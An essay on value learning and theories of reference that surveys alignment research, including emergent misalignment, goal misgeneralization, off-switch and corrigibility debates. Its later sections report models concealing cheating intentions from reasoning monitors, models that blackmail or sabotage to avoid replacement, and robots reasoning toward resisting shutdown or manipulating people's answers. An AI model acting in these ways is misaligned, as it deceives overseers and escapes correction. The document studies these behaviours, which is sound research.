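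A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 against the truth on the same activations where the earlier probe had failed, so the model had kept the true bit while giving the false one. This doesn't show much about understanding, because the prompt stated the bit and the model might only have retained a copy. It does show that a probe can fail while the information is still present. Treating the earlier probe as a truth probe could therefore have led someone to conclude wrongly that the model had stopped representing the truth.

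The care home example has the same problem. When the staff judge correctly, "the resident is well" and "staff would tick 'well'" get the same label, so researchers who train a probe on those cases can't tell which one it measures. To find out, they need cases where they know the staff are wrong.

Whether a model tracks more than surface features can change from week to week during its initial training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during that training. In one test, the prompt contained examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The questions were about claims that sound false but are true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had learned from the examples to judge whether a claim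 sounds true would get these questions wrong.

The models repeatedly switched between following the truth and following what sounded true. Such switches can be abrupt. In a simpler test, Wen and colleagues gave the models arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The pattern suggests 4, but the correct answer is 8. OLMo3-32B, an open model, got 81% of such questions right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

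A model can return to relying on surface features after it has learned a deeper method. Wen and colleagues suggest that deeper and shallower methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which one the model uses. Larger models were more stable, but they also switched between methods on harder tasks.

### Recognising harm and refusing to help

A model can represent a value without that value affecting its behavior. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared how a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 represents moral content with what makes it refuse requests.

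The model developed its moral representation during its initial training on text. Later training to make it a helpful assistant rotated that representation by about 40 degrees but otherwise left it unchanged. The direction that controls refusals had only a weak counterpart in the model before assistant training, so that training seems to have largely created it. When Reblitz-Richardson removed this direction, refusals in the test fell from 25% to zero, while the model's moral judgements barely changed.

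To find out what the refusals depended on, Reblitz-Richardson copied increasingly large parts of the moral representation from one request to a closely matched one. Copying more of the representation had a greater effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing at about the level produced by a single direction for harm. Roughly three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation.

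So OLMo-3's refusals don't depend on everything it represents about morality. A model like this might correctly judge that it is wrong to isolate an elderly man from his friends, and still help a carer write messages that isolate him, because nothing in the request activates the direction for harm. But the causal test used only 42 pairs of requests and one model, and results varied in other models. Llama's refusals seemed to depend on moral content more broadly. GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning could change its decision from refusing to complying, or from complying to refusing.

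### The coin at the end of the level

Behaviour is often easier to test than internals, but most tests of moral behaviour make the task too easy. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases. In almost all of the evaluations, somebody had already highlighted the morally relevant details. By their count, only one gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find those details. A model that reads "a carer slowly talks an elderly man out of seeing his friends" has been told most of the answer. In practice, it might have only a visitors' book with fewer and fewer names in it. A model might therefore pass the usual tests by responding only to the way people describe wrongdoing.

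*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) reports the classic experiment on behaviour under distribution shift, which didn't involve morality. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it has to run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end anyway. This is called goal misgeneralization, a failure in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal.

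The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, which rules out the explanation that it couldn't cope with the new levels. Its behaviour also rules out a learned goal of reaching the coin wherever it is, but is consistent with several others, including reaching the end of the level, reaching the wall and moving right. The coin's position would count as a spurious correlation, which Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) define in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* as a non-causal correlation in the training data that changes in the test data.

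The CoinRun agent was a small network that had no information about coins before its training. A current language model has been trained on text about coins and can follow an instruction to collect one, so you wouldn't expect it to fail in quite this way. The more relevant experiments on current models involve training that conflicts with what they have already learned.

### When narrow training spreads

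In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on insecure computer code became misaligned in many unrelated areas, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The code in a typical training example might copy a file and then let anyone modify it. The test questions include what to do about a husband the user has had enough of. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that later studies found emergent misalignment after training on risky financial advice and on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

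Training the models to write insecure code also changed their advice about marriage, so they had learned more than how to write insecure code. This suggests that something in the models already connected bad code with bad advice, even though the two share almost no words. The result is some of the best evidence that models group harmful things by more than their surface features.

But follow-up studies suggest that the connection might be personas, internal patterns that correspond to a type of character, rather than harm. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. By strengthening single features, they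 made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They could also bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

So the insecure code may have taught the models to act like a villain. "What a villain would do" covers a lot of harm, so it would give the same answers as the concept of harm on most test questions. The answers could differ for a carer who is gentle and means well but takes over an old man's life, since nobody in that story resembles a villain. The persona studies don't test such cases. *Sports Team Preferences* also reports that models trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act in general as if they were living in the 19th century, which makes the persona explanation more plausible.

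Misalignment also spreads less regularly than early descriptions suggested. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the spread varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning partly predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints of the same model on the same insecure code, and some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer, so the training examples can't be the whole explanation.

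None of this shows that the concept of harm changed. A model that gives vicious advice may still represent the advice as vicious, just as the con artist recognises honesty. The fine-tuning may have left that representation alone and made the model favour harmful outputs over harmless ones. Steering works in both directions, which fits that explanation.

### Teaching the reasons

If training examples don't fully explain how a model generalises, developers may be able to change how it generalises from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using cheese preferences. They first trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different sets of documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to valuing affordability, and the other attributed the same preferences to a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on identical examples,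 such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie.

The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The experiment shows that what a model read beforehand can determine which value it learns, and that the cheese examples alone did not determine it.

This result doesn't favour either theory of reference. It fits descriptivism, since the two models were given the same cases and differed only in the accompanying descriptions, but externalists can count the documents containing those descriptions as part of each model's history.

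Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. Models acting as a company's email agent discovered that they might be replaced and could do something harmful to prevent it. Training one model on documents about how an AI should regard its own replacement, and then on ordinary conversations, reduced its rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5%. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48%. In a second model, this difference nearly disappeared with enough conversation data.

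Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied similar scenarios in *Teaching Claude Why*, a paper from Anthropic, which develops Claude. Their tests tempted an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the AI always resisted. Surprisingly, the rate fell only to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also discussed its ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

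Even this wasn't strong evidence of a better general concept, because training on such scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The results fit a model that learned "behave well in stories like these" at least as well as one that learned "don't harm people to get what you want".

Training on examples in which the AI helped a user think through an ethical dilemma worked better than training on scenarios in which the AI itself was tempted. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice improved results on the original tests as much as a set of temptation scenarios 28 times larger, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. Since the AI in the advice examples never faced a temptation, the improvement can't come from recognising familiar temptations. The model must have learned something general enough to carry over from a user's choices to its own.

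That could be a better grasp of what is wrong with blackmail, a stronger tendency to act on what the model already represented, or a more detailed picture of the character the model should play. Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence that character matters. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So its earlier safety training had not given it an aversion to sabotage that was independent of the role it was playing.

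Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail in tests after training on temptation scenarios. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models. So its near-perfect score on the blackmail tests does not show that it had learned to behave well in general.

Training can also improve a model's written reasoning without improving its behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model largely stopped revealing the intention but still cheated at a significant rate.

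Someone reading only the reasoning might have concluded that the model had stopped cheating. The experiment rules out that inference, but it doesn't show that the model lacked a concept of cheating. The model may even have needed one to tell which thoughts to leave out. The concept could have been accurate, with training changing only how the model used it.

### Why no finite test settles what a concept refers to

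Experiments have ruled out some serious hypotheses, as described above, but no number of experiments would settle the question. Any set of tests covers a limited number of cases, so some rival concept always fits them all, as "grue" fits every emerald seen so far.

Some arithmetic shows how easily such a rival can survive. Suppose a model agrees with a panel of doctors on 1,000 randomly chosen cases of wellbeing. You can then be 95% confident that it would disagree with them in no more than about 0.3% of cases like these. Now take a rival concept that differs from wellbeing in one case out of 10,000. A model with the rival concept would pass all 1,000 tests with probability

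0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90.

If the model is later used where those rare cases are common, the 0.3% bound no longer applies. Adversarial testers can search for the rare cases directly, which is much more efficient than sampling at random, but they can search only for differences they have thought of.

Looking inside the model runs into the same problem. Researchers interpret a probe or a feature by comparing its activity with labels, and the labels fit more than one property. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals instead of allies, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. You couldn't have known from the ally data which probe to trust. Intervening on a representation is more informative, because it shows what the representation does, but you still have to decide which property its effects correspond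 to.

Even if you could run every possible test, you would learn only how the model is disposed to respond. As Kripke's sceptic argues, those dispositions don't determine which of its responses are mistakes. A theory of reference is supposed to provide the standard for what counts as a mistake.

How much the tests tell us about what a model's concepts refer to depends on the theory of reference. For a descriptivist, they reveal much of the role that fixes reference. Liga and colleagues uncovered part of that role when they found that models can tell a moral matter from a merely prudential one. A descriptivist still has to weigh the parts of the role against one another and ask what in the world fits them best. For an externalist, the tests leave out facts that matter to reference. Putnam's two Oscars would have passed all the same tests about "water", though their words referred to different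 liquids.

### Could every failure be a mistake about the right thing?

Externalists can therefore accept all the failures described here and still hold that the concepts refer to what developers intended. A probe that flags "How can I kill a Python process?" could be detecting harm, but inaccurately. A model that follows what sounds true could have a concept that refers to truth but apply it wrongly, as people often do.

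Externalism about reference can be applied even to the CoinRun agent, which was rewarded in training for reaching the coin, not the wall behind it. If reference depends on what a history of selection rewarded, the agent's goal may have been about the coin. On that reading, when it ran to the end of a level whose coin was elsewhere, it was looking for the coin in the wrong place. The obvious objection is that it ran past the coin on the way, which an agent looking for the coin shouldn't do. Externalists can reply that Archimedes could have held false gold and mistaken it for gold, and his concept would still have referred to gold.

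This reply seems weaker for the agent than for Archimedes. He could have melted the metal and changed his mind, whereas the agent's weights were fixed after training and it did nothing that amounted to checking. An externalist who requires some capacity for correction would probably say that the agent's goal was the end of the level, while one who requires only the right history can still say it was the coin, and no further test of the agent's behaviour would prove this wrong.

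The case for the right referent is weaker for the care-home system than for the CoinRun agent, because training rewarded the system for matching the staff's ticks, which were sometimes wrong. An externalist could still appeal to the developers' intentions. But a finding that no label had ever depended on a resident's actual condition would be good evidence against a causal link to wellbeing, even if the system had passed every test so far.

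If a concept can refer to harm while its user misses almost any number of harmful cases, then knowing that it refers to harm is little help in predicting how many they will miss. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent failed much less often when the coin was away from its usual place in even a few per cent of the training levels. An externalist might say that those levels taught the agent to recognise what it was already looking for, while a descriptivist might say that they gave it a new goal. Both would expect the agent to reach more coins, but neither could have worked out from their theory how many such levels it would need.

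## Can value learning succeed on either view?

Value learning succeeds if a system learns to act on people's values, including in cases its training didn't cover. To do this, it presumably needs value concepts that refer to the right things, and the two theories of reference set different conditions for that.

Descriptivism requires the care-home system to learn enough true things about wellbeing for wellbeing to fit its beliefs better than docility does. It would have to learn, for example, that people hide pain and that a quiet resident may be miserable. This is demanding, but the system can also use these beliefs to recognise cases of wellbeing.

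Externalism requires the right connection, such as a chain of use that leads back to people who talk about wellbeing, or labels that depended on how residents were actually doing. A language model might acquire the chain of use just by reading. But most of its beliefs about wellbeing could still be false, so this standard may be easy to meet, and developers may learn little from it about what the system will do. Under either theory, a system could also meet the condition while its motivating state is directed at something else, such as approval.

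Both conditions assume that people's own value concepts pick out something in the world, and that an AI can represent it.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth questions this assumption in *The Pointers Problem*, using a simplified model of a person. The person has a world-model, which is a network of variables connected by cause and effect, and chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

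E[u(X) | a]

Here X stands for variables in the person's own world-model. Most of them are latent, meaning the person infers them instead of observing them. Our eyes register light, and from that we infer trees, cars and other people. Our values mostly concern these inferred things.

People also care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. You want your sister to be happy, which is different from wanting her to look happy to you. You can also value the happiness of strangers you will never think about, because the model fills in details only when a decision requires them. Some variables may correspond to nothing real. For example, someone might want their ancestors' ghosts to be happy even though ghosts don't exist.

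In the pointers problem, Wentworth asks which features of the world, or of another agent's model, correspond to the variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means here. This is close to the question philosophers try to answer with theories of reference, but the answer must also be precise enough to build into an AI's objective.

In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows you pictures from several possible worlds and asks you to rank them. In some of these worlds, there is a genocide in a distant country. You rank a world low when you see mass graves on the news, but you overlook the other genocides. The AI may conclude that you prefer genocides that stay out of the news. It would then have learned what raises your estimate of your utility, when you wanted it to learn what raises the utility itself.

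Asking you to rank the AI's actions instead wouldn't solve this. You can't foresee all their effects, and some actions may not fit your world-model. A premodern thinker, for example, could not have ranked plans for genetic engineering.

If an AI meant to help a person uses that person's world-model, it will therefore make bad predictions wherever the model is wrong. But if it uses a better model of its own, that model may not contain the variables that the person's values depend on.

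The dilemma is less severe for "tree" than for "ghost" because, as Wentworth points out, even an alien with a very different world-model could notice the pattern that trees form. A descriptivist could then say that "tree" refers to the pattern that best fits the role, and an externalist could say that it refers to the pattern people have been in contact with, but these would usually be the same pattern.

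Many value concepts probably fall somewhere between trees, which exist, and ghosts, which don't. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, uses depression as an example. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes its symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI models all these problems accurately but has no variable for depression itself. It shouldn't adopt the cruder human model, because that would make it worse at helping. It also shouldn't try to convince people that their depression is cured.

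The post suggests starting from the point of view of the people who want help. They can ask whether, as far as they can judge, the AI's estimates of how depressed someone is follow the truth rather than their own estimates. You might trust an outstanding psychiatrist more than yourself on this, even if you couldn't follow the psychiatrist's theory. This test seems better than demanding an exact translation between the two models, because it lets the AI know more than the people it helps. But people can also trust a system because it is persuasive, so they would need evidence about its design and record as well as its explanations.

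Ghosts raise a harder problem if someone's whole morality depends on them. Suppose you justify honesty and family loyalty by saying that they please your ancestors' ghosts, and then you learn that there are no ghosts. Like the Christian who loses her faith, you would have to decide which of these values to keep. An AI might predict your first reaction correctly, but you might not trust that reaction yourself and would want time to think.

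### Learning someone's concepts along with their values

Even when a person's concepts correspond to real things, an AI can misread the person's values by assuming the person sees a situation the way the AI does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes this person knows what a bike lane is might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

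The example concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what someone does and infers the rewards they are pursuing. The standard method assumes that the person plans using an accurate picture of how actions lead to outcomes. Rane and colleagues let the system infer that picture too. They call it a construal, meaning the simplified version of a situation that somebody uses to make plans. If ζ is the observed behaviour, R the person's rewards and T̃ their construal, the system calculates

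P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

Their formal result limits how far apart two learners can be in performance on the real task, where one takes the construal into account and the other assumes that the person sees the task as it is. The gap is at most

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × d,

where R_max is the size of the largest reward, γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before, and d measures the worst mismatch between the real task and the construal.

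Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and d is 0.1, so that for the worst action the person puts five percentage points of probability on the wrong outcomes. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 9. With γ at 0.95, it rises to 38, close to 40, the largest possible gap. The formula therefore allows a small conceptual mismatch to do great damage over a long task, but it is only an upper limit and doesn't show that such damage occurs.

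Rane and colleagues ran simulations based on a story about Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through unlocked buildings, but she thinks the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. In the simulated mazes, a walker who overlooked the shortcuts reached her preferred goal in only one maze out of three. The standard learner inferred with high confidence that she preferred the other goal. The learner that also inferred her construal of the maze identified her preference correctly.

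The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred and whether the walker knew about the shortcuts. In the difficult scenario, 70% of participants identified the preference correctly, compared with 98 or 99% in the other three. Their answers about preferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint model and 0.757 with the standard one. Those correlations cover only four scenarios, and the instructions told participants that some walkers might overlook the shortcuts. The experiment is good evidence that people can reason about what someone else has not noticed, but weaker evidence that they do so unprompted.

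This approach could help in the care home. The rule "the resident is well", with a small chance of random error, fitted the staff's 1,000 labels much worse than "what staff would tick". But the hypothesis that staff want to record wellbeing and can't see hidden pain also fits all 1,000 labels. A learner that considered this hypothesis would no longer have to choose "what staff would tick" for its better fit, but its choice would depend on its prior.

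Rane and colleagues' approach doesn't solve the pointers problem. The learner had the real map and Alice's was a simplified version of it, so everything in her model was also in the learner's. In the depression example, by contrast, the human model contains a variable that the AI's model lacks. The learner also needs a set of possible construals to choose from. Rane and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and they acknowledge that this would clearly be insufficient in the real world.

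### Wanting what people want

A system that has identified what somebody wants could adopt it as its own aim in two ways, which philosophers call de re and de dicto. If Alice wants oranges, a system with a de re aim tries to get oranges, whether or not it knows that she wants them. A system with a de dicto aim has the goal "get whatever Alice wants", and it may be wrong about what she wants.

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, meant de dicto. An AI that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them is aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. The definition covers the AI's motives and leaves its knowledge as a separate problem. But Christiano also says that the meaning of "what the operator wants" is unclear, and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem.

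The difference matters most when preferences change. If Alice comes to prefer pears to oranges, the de re system will keep bringing oranges, while the de dicto system has a reason to find out about the pears. But a de dicto system could also achieve its aim by persuading Alice to want whatever is easiest to get.

Copying a want raises a further problem, because wants often refer to the person who has them. A discussion under the post *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* gives the example of a human who wants a cookie. A robot that copied this want word for word would want a cookie for itself. One commenter replies that inverse reinforcement learning normally avoids this, because the robot would learn that the human should get the cookie.

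### Pointing with examples

The most common strategy is to show a system examples and let it infer the target. This relies mainly on the externalist idea that examples can fix what a concept refers to before anyone can describe it. For a descriptivist, examples supply only part of the role that determines what the concept refers to.

A system that learns this way can easily end up with a mistaken de re aim. If it learns to keep residents quiet, it will keep doing so even after finding out that they hate the quiet, unless another of its motivations connects quietness to what they want. It could also acquire a de dicto aim with the wrong description, such as to bring about whatever the staff would tick.

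*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains how the same feedback can support different aims. Suppose an AI's owner keeps calling its actions "friendly". One kind of learner comes to care about hearing the word, so it gains by tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else it cares about, so tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable. Developers want the second kind, but both can behave identically while the owner is hard to fool.

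Learning from people's choices instead of their labels doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose Alice always chooses tea over coffee. She may like tea and choose what she likes, or she may hate tea and choose what she hates. The second explanation is absurd, but it fits every choice. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* describes an argument by Stuart Armstrong that a preference for simple explanations can't rule out explanations like the second, so the learner needs further assumptions about people. We clearly have some, since we often correctly infer what other people want.

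Even if we assume that Alice chooses well, we still can't learn from her choices how much she values the happiness of people she will never affect. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) likewise treats a person's values as a function over all the outcomes they care about, and notes that many such functions fit the same behaviour.

### Describing the target indirectly

Developers could give an AI a description that picks out the target values without listing them, instead of giving it examples. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal "Maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope." The envelope is sealed, but the AI can form hypotheses about its contents, assign them probabilities and act on its best guess while it learns more.

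This is a descriptivist strategy. The phrase "the values described in the envelope" picks out a target for an AI that knows nothing else about it, much as "Jack the Ripper" picked out a murderer the police had not identified. The AI's aim is de dicto, so it has a reason to correct its mistakes about the contents. But if the description covers whatever is in the envelope at any given time, the AI could replace the letter with one describing values that are easier to satisfy. To prevent this, the developers would have to specify the letter they originally sealed.

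The AI would also have to interpret the letter. If the writer asks for "wellbeing", the AI needs to know what the writer's word refers to, which is the original problem. An indirect description helps only if its terms are easier to pin down than the values themselves.

Proposals for real systems replace the envelope with facts about people. The best known is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if we knew more, thought better and had grown up together for longer. Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity. He argues in *Superintelligence* that because our present views about what is good are probably badly flawed, we should leave some of the work of improving them to a system that is better at it.

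Extrapolated volition has much in common with Jackson's "mature folk morality" and faces the same objections. People might never converge, however much they learned, and "thought better" may itself be a value term. An externalist could reply that people who learned more would be finding out about something their words already referred to. But to carry out the extrapolation, the system would still have to know which changes in people's opinions count as learning.

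Christiano has proposed a more concrete version, which *Superintelligence 21* also describes. The AI would aim at what a particular simulated person would report as their values after a great deal of computation, with the ability to make virtual copies of themselves. The developers would specify the person as the simplest system that matches detailed data about a real human. This description is more precise, but it can still pick out the wrong thing, because the simulated person might go mad or come to hold values that the original would have rejected. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) says extrapolated volition may be very difficult to implement and looks for less ideal alternatives that would be easier.

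### Continuing to ask

A system that keeps deferring to people doesn't need an accurate target at the start. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide. The robot's objective is to do what is good for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. If the human reaches for the off switch, the robot learns that its plan was probably bad. It would not learn this if lightning disabled it.

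Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains the model using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will agree with 60% probability, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If Alice always answers according to her real preferences, asking is never worse than acting without asking.

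That assumption turns out to be very important. Suppose Rob is more confident, and thinks the value lies between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Let ε be the chance that Alice's answer doesn't reflect what she wants, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

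If ε is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. Neth points out that Rob would still have no reason to avoid hearing Alice's answer. But Rob could listen and then ignore her, so listening doesn't amount to deferring.

You could reply that Rob is right not to defer when Alice's answers are unreliable. Neth accepts this if Rob began with reasonable beliefs about what she wants. But designers make Rob uncertain so that they don't have to specify Alice's preferences correctly in advance, and specifying reasonable initial beliefs about those preferences may be just as hard.

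A more general objection is that deference ends when the system has learned all it can. As *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* explains, a robot that already knows the value of its plan has no incentive to let a human switch it off. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) This may do no harm if the robot is right about what people want, but it is dangerous if the robot has become confident and is wrong.

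*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a debate about this between Yudkowsky and Russell. Yudkowsky's side argues that a robot would do better to resist being switched off, keep collecting evidence about people's preferences, and then act on its final estimate. If the rule it uses to interpret the evidence is faulty, that estimate will be wrong however much evidence it collects. In the article's deliberately silly example, the robot is certain that people want paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and fills the universe with red paperclips.

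Russell replies that a robot could reach this state only if it began by assigning zero probability to every other possibility, which no sensible designer would allow. While it remains uncertain, it has reasons to be cautious and ask permission. Yudkowsky answers that even an uncertain robot will stop asking once it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain. He also thinks that any learning rule we now know how to state would lead to an estimate far from human values.

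Russell is right that a prior of zero is a special case. Suppose a robot gives the true hypothesis a probability of one in a million. Twenty independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if that hypothesis is true as if it is false, would bring the odds to about even. If the probability is zero, no evidence can raise it. But the pointers problem gives some support to Yudkowsky. A robot can't assign a probability to a hypothesis that it has no variables to express, so the truth could be missing from its hypotheses even if no designer chose to exclude it.

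If the overconfident robot's rule for interpreting evidence is simply what it means by "what people want", a descriptivist may have to say that the robot has found what it was looking for. An externalist can say that the robot's concept refers to what people really want and that the robot has made a mistake. The externalist's description seems more natural, but people would still need the robot to be able to discover its mistake, and having the right referent doesn't ensure that it can.

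A system can also interfere with the answers it gets. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) shows that an agent still learning its future values may have reason to manipulate the process, because it acts on its current values. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids this. Giving a system a de re aim, fixed on what Alice wants today, would also remove its reason to change her mind. But the system would then ignore her if she changed her mind herself.

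### Does alignment require language?

Deference is much easier when people can explain what they want. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) goes further and argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. LaCroix treats alignment as a principal–agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent.

According to LaCroix, such problems come mainly from missing information, not from conflicting aims. In the standard economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes even a selfish agent do what the principal wants. But two parties with identical aims can fail if they can't share information. Suppose one picks a number and both win a prize if the other guesses it. They will probably lose unless they can communicate. LaCroix concludes that complicated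 gaps in information require language, because only language can express goals in as much detail as necessary.

LaCroix also argues that fixed objective functions are as rigid as the hand-written rules of early AI. Human values change, so people need some way to tell a system when theirs do. Inferring the change from behaviour is too slow and ambiguous when the system could ask people directly.

The guessing game shows that shared aims aren't enough, but the result about contracts is less convincing for AI, because a contract controls an agent only if somebody can enforce it. If a very capable system could ignore any penalty, complete information about its plans might not help us. LaCroix acknowledges that the economic model is an idealisation and that language is not sufficient for alignment. Whether language is necessary depends on what counts as "robust", since people can teach a guide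 dog quite complicated tasks with gestures and rewards. LaCroix's weaker claim, that language is highly valuable for aligning values, is easier to defend.

LaCroix sees little reason for optimism in language models, holding that their outputs are literally meaningless on any theory of meaning. Externalists such as Koch would disagree, because they think a model's words can inherit reference from its training texts. But the argument about information doesn't depend on who is right. If a manager tells a model to keep residents comfortable, the model can ask whether that includes sedating them and act on the answer. This closes a gap in information even if the model's words have no meaning of their own. LaCroix also allows that a merely functional understanding of language might be enough to solve some alignment problems.

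Language is less helpful for finding out what the system itself aims at. A system that aims for approval can give the same reassuring answers as one that aims to help residents, so developers need some other way to check its answers.

### Which obstacles depend on the theory of reference?

Some of these obstacles depend on which theory of reference is true. If descriptivism is true, a system trained on the records of a bad care home may have no concept of wellbeing until developers correct many of its beliefs. If externalism is true, the system might already have the concept, and developers should worry more about whether its labels ever depended on residents' real condition.

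The theory of reference also matters for human concepts that fit the world badly. Suppose "depression" refers to whatever fits the description "a single hidden cause of these symptoms". If no such cause exists, the word refers to nothing, and people who wanted to cure depression were not aiming at any real condition. A descriptivist can avoid this result by letting the word refer to something that nearly fits the description. An externalist can say that the word always referred to whatever condition people were responding to, so an AI with a better model of that condition can still treat it.

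Other obstacles remain on any theory of reference. Alice's choice of tea fits more than one account of what she wants, no matter how her concept of tea gets its reference. Her answers will sometimes mislead Rob, and the 1.2% figure is the same for descriptivists and externalists. A system that aims to satisfy her may still gain by changing what she wants. When people disagree about how much freedom to give up for safety, somebody has to decide whose view the system should follow, even if everyone means the same thing by "freedom".

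On both theories, how a concept connects to the motivating state is also a separate problem from what the concept refers to. Suppose the company proved that its care-home system's concept of wellbeing refers to wellbeing. It would still have to find out whether the system calls a doctor for a resident who is smiling but in pain, and whether it would do so if the staff preferred not to know.
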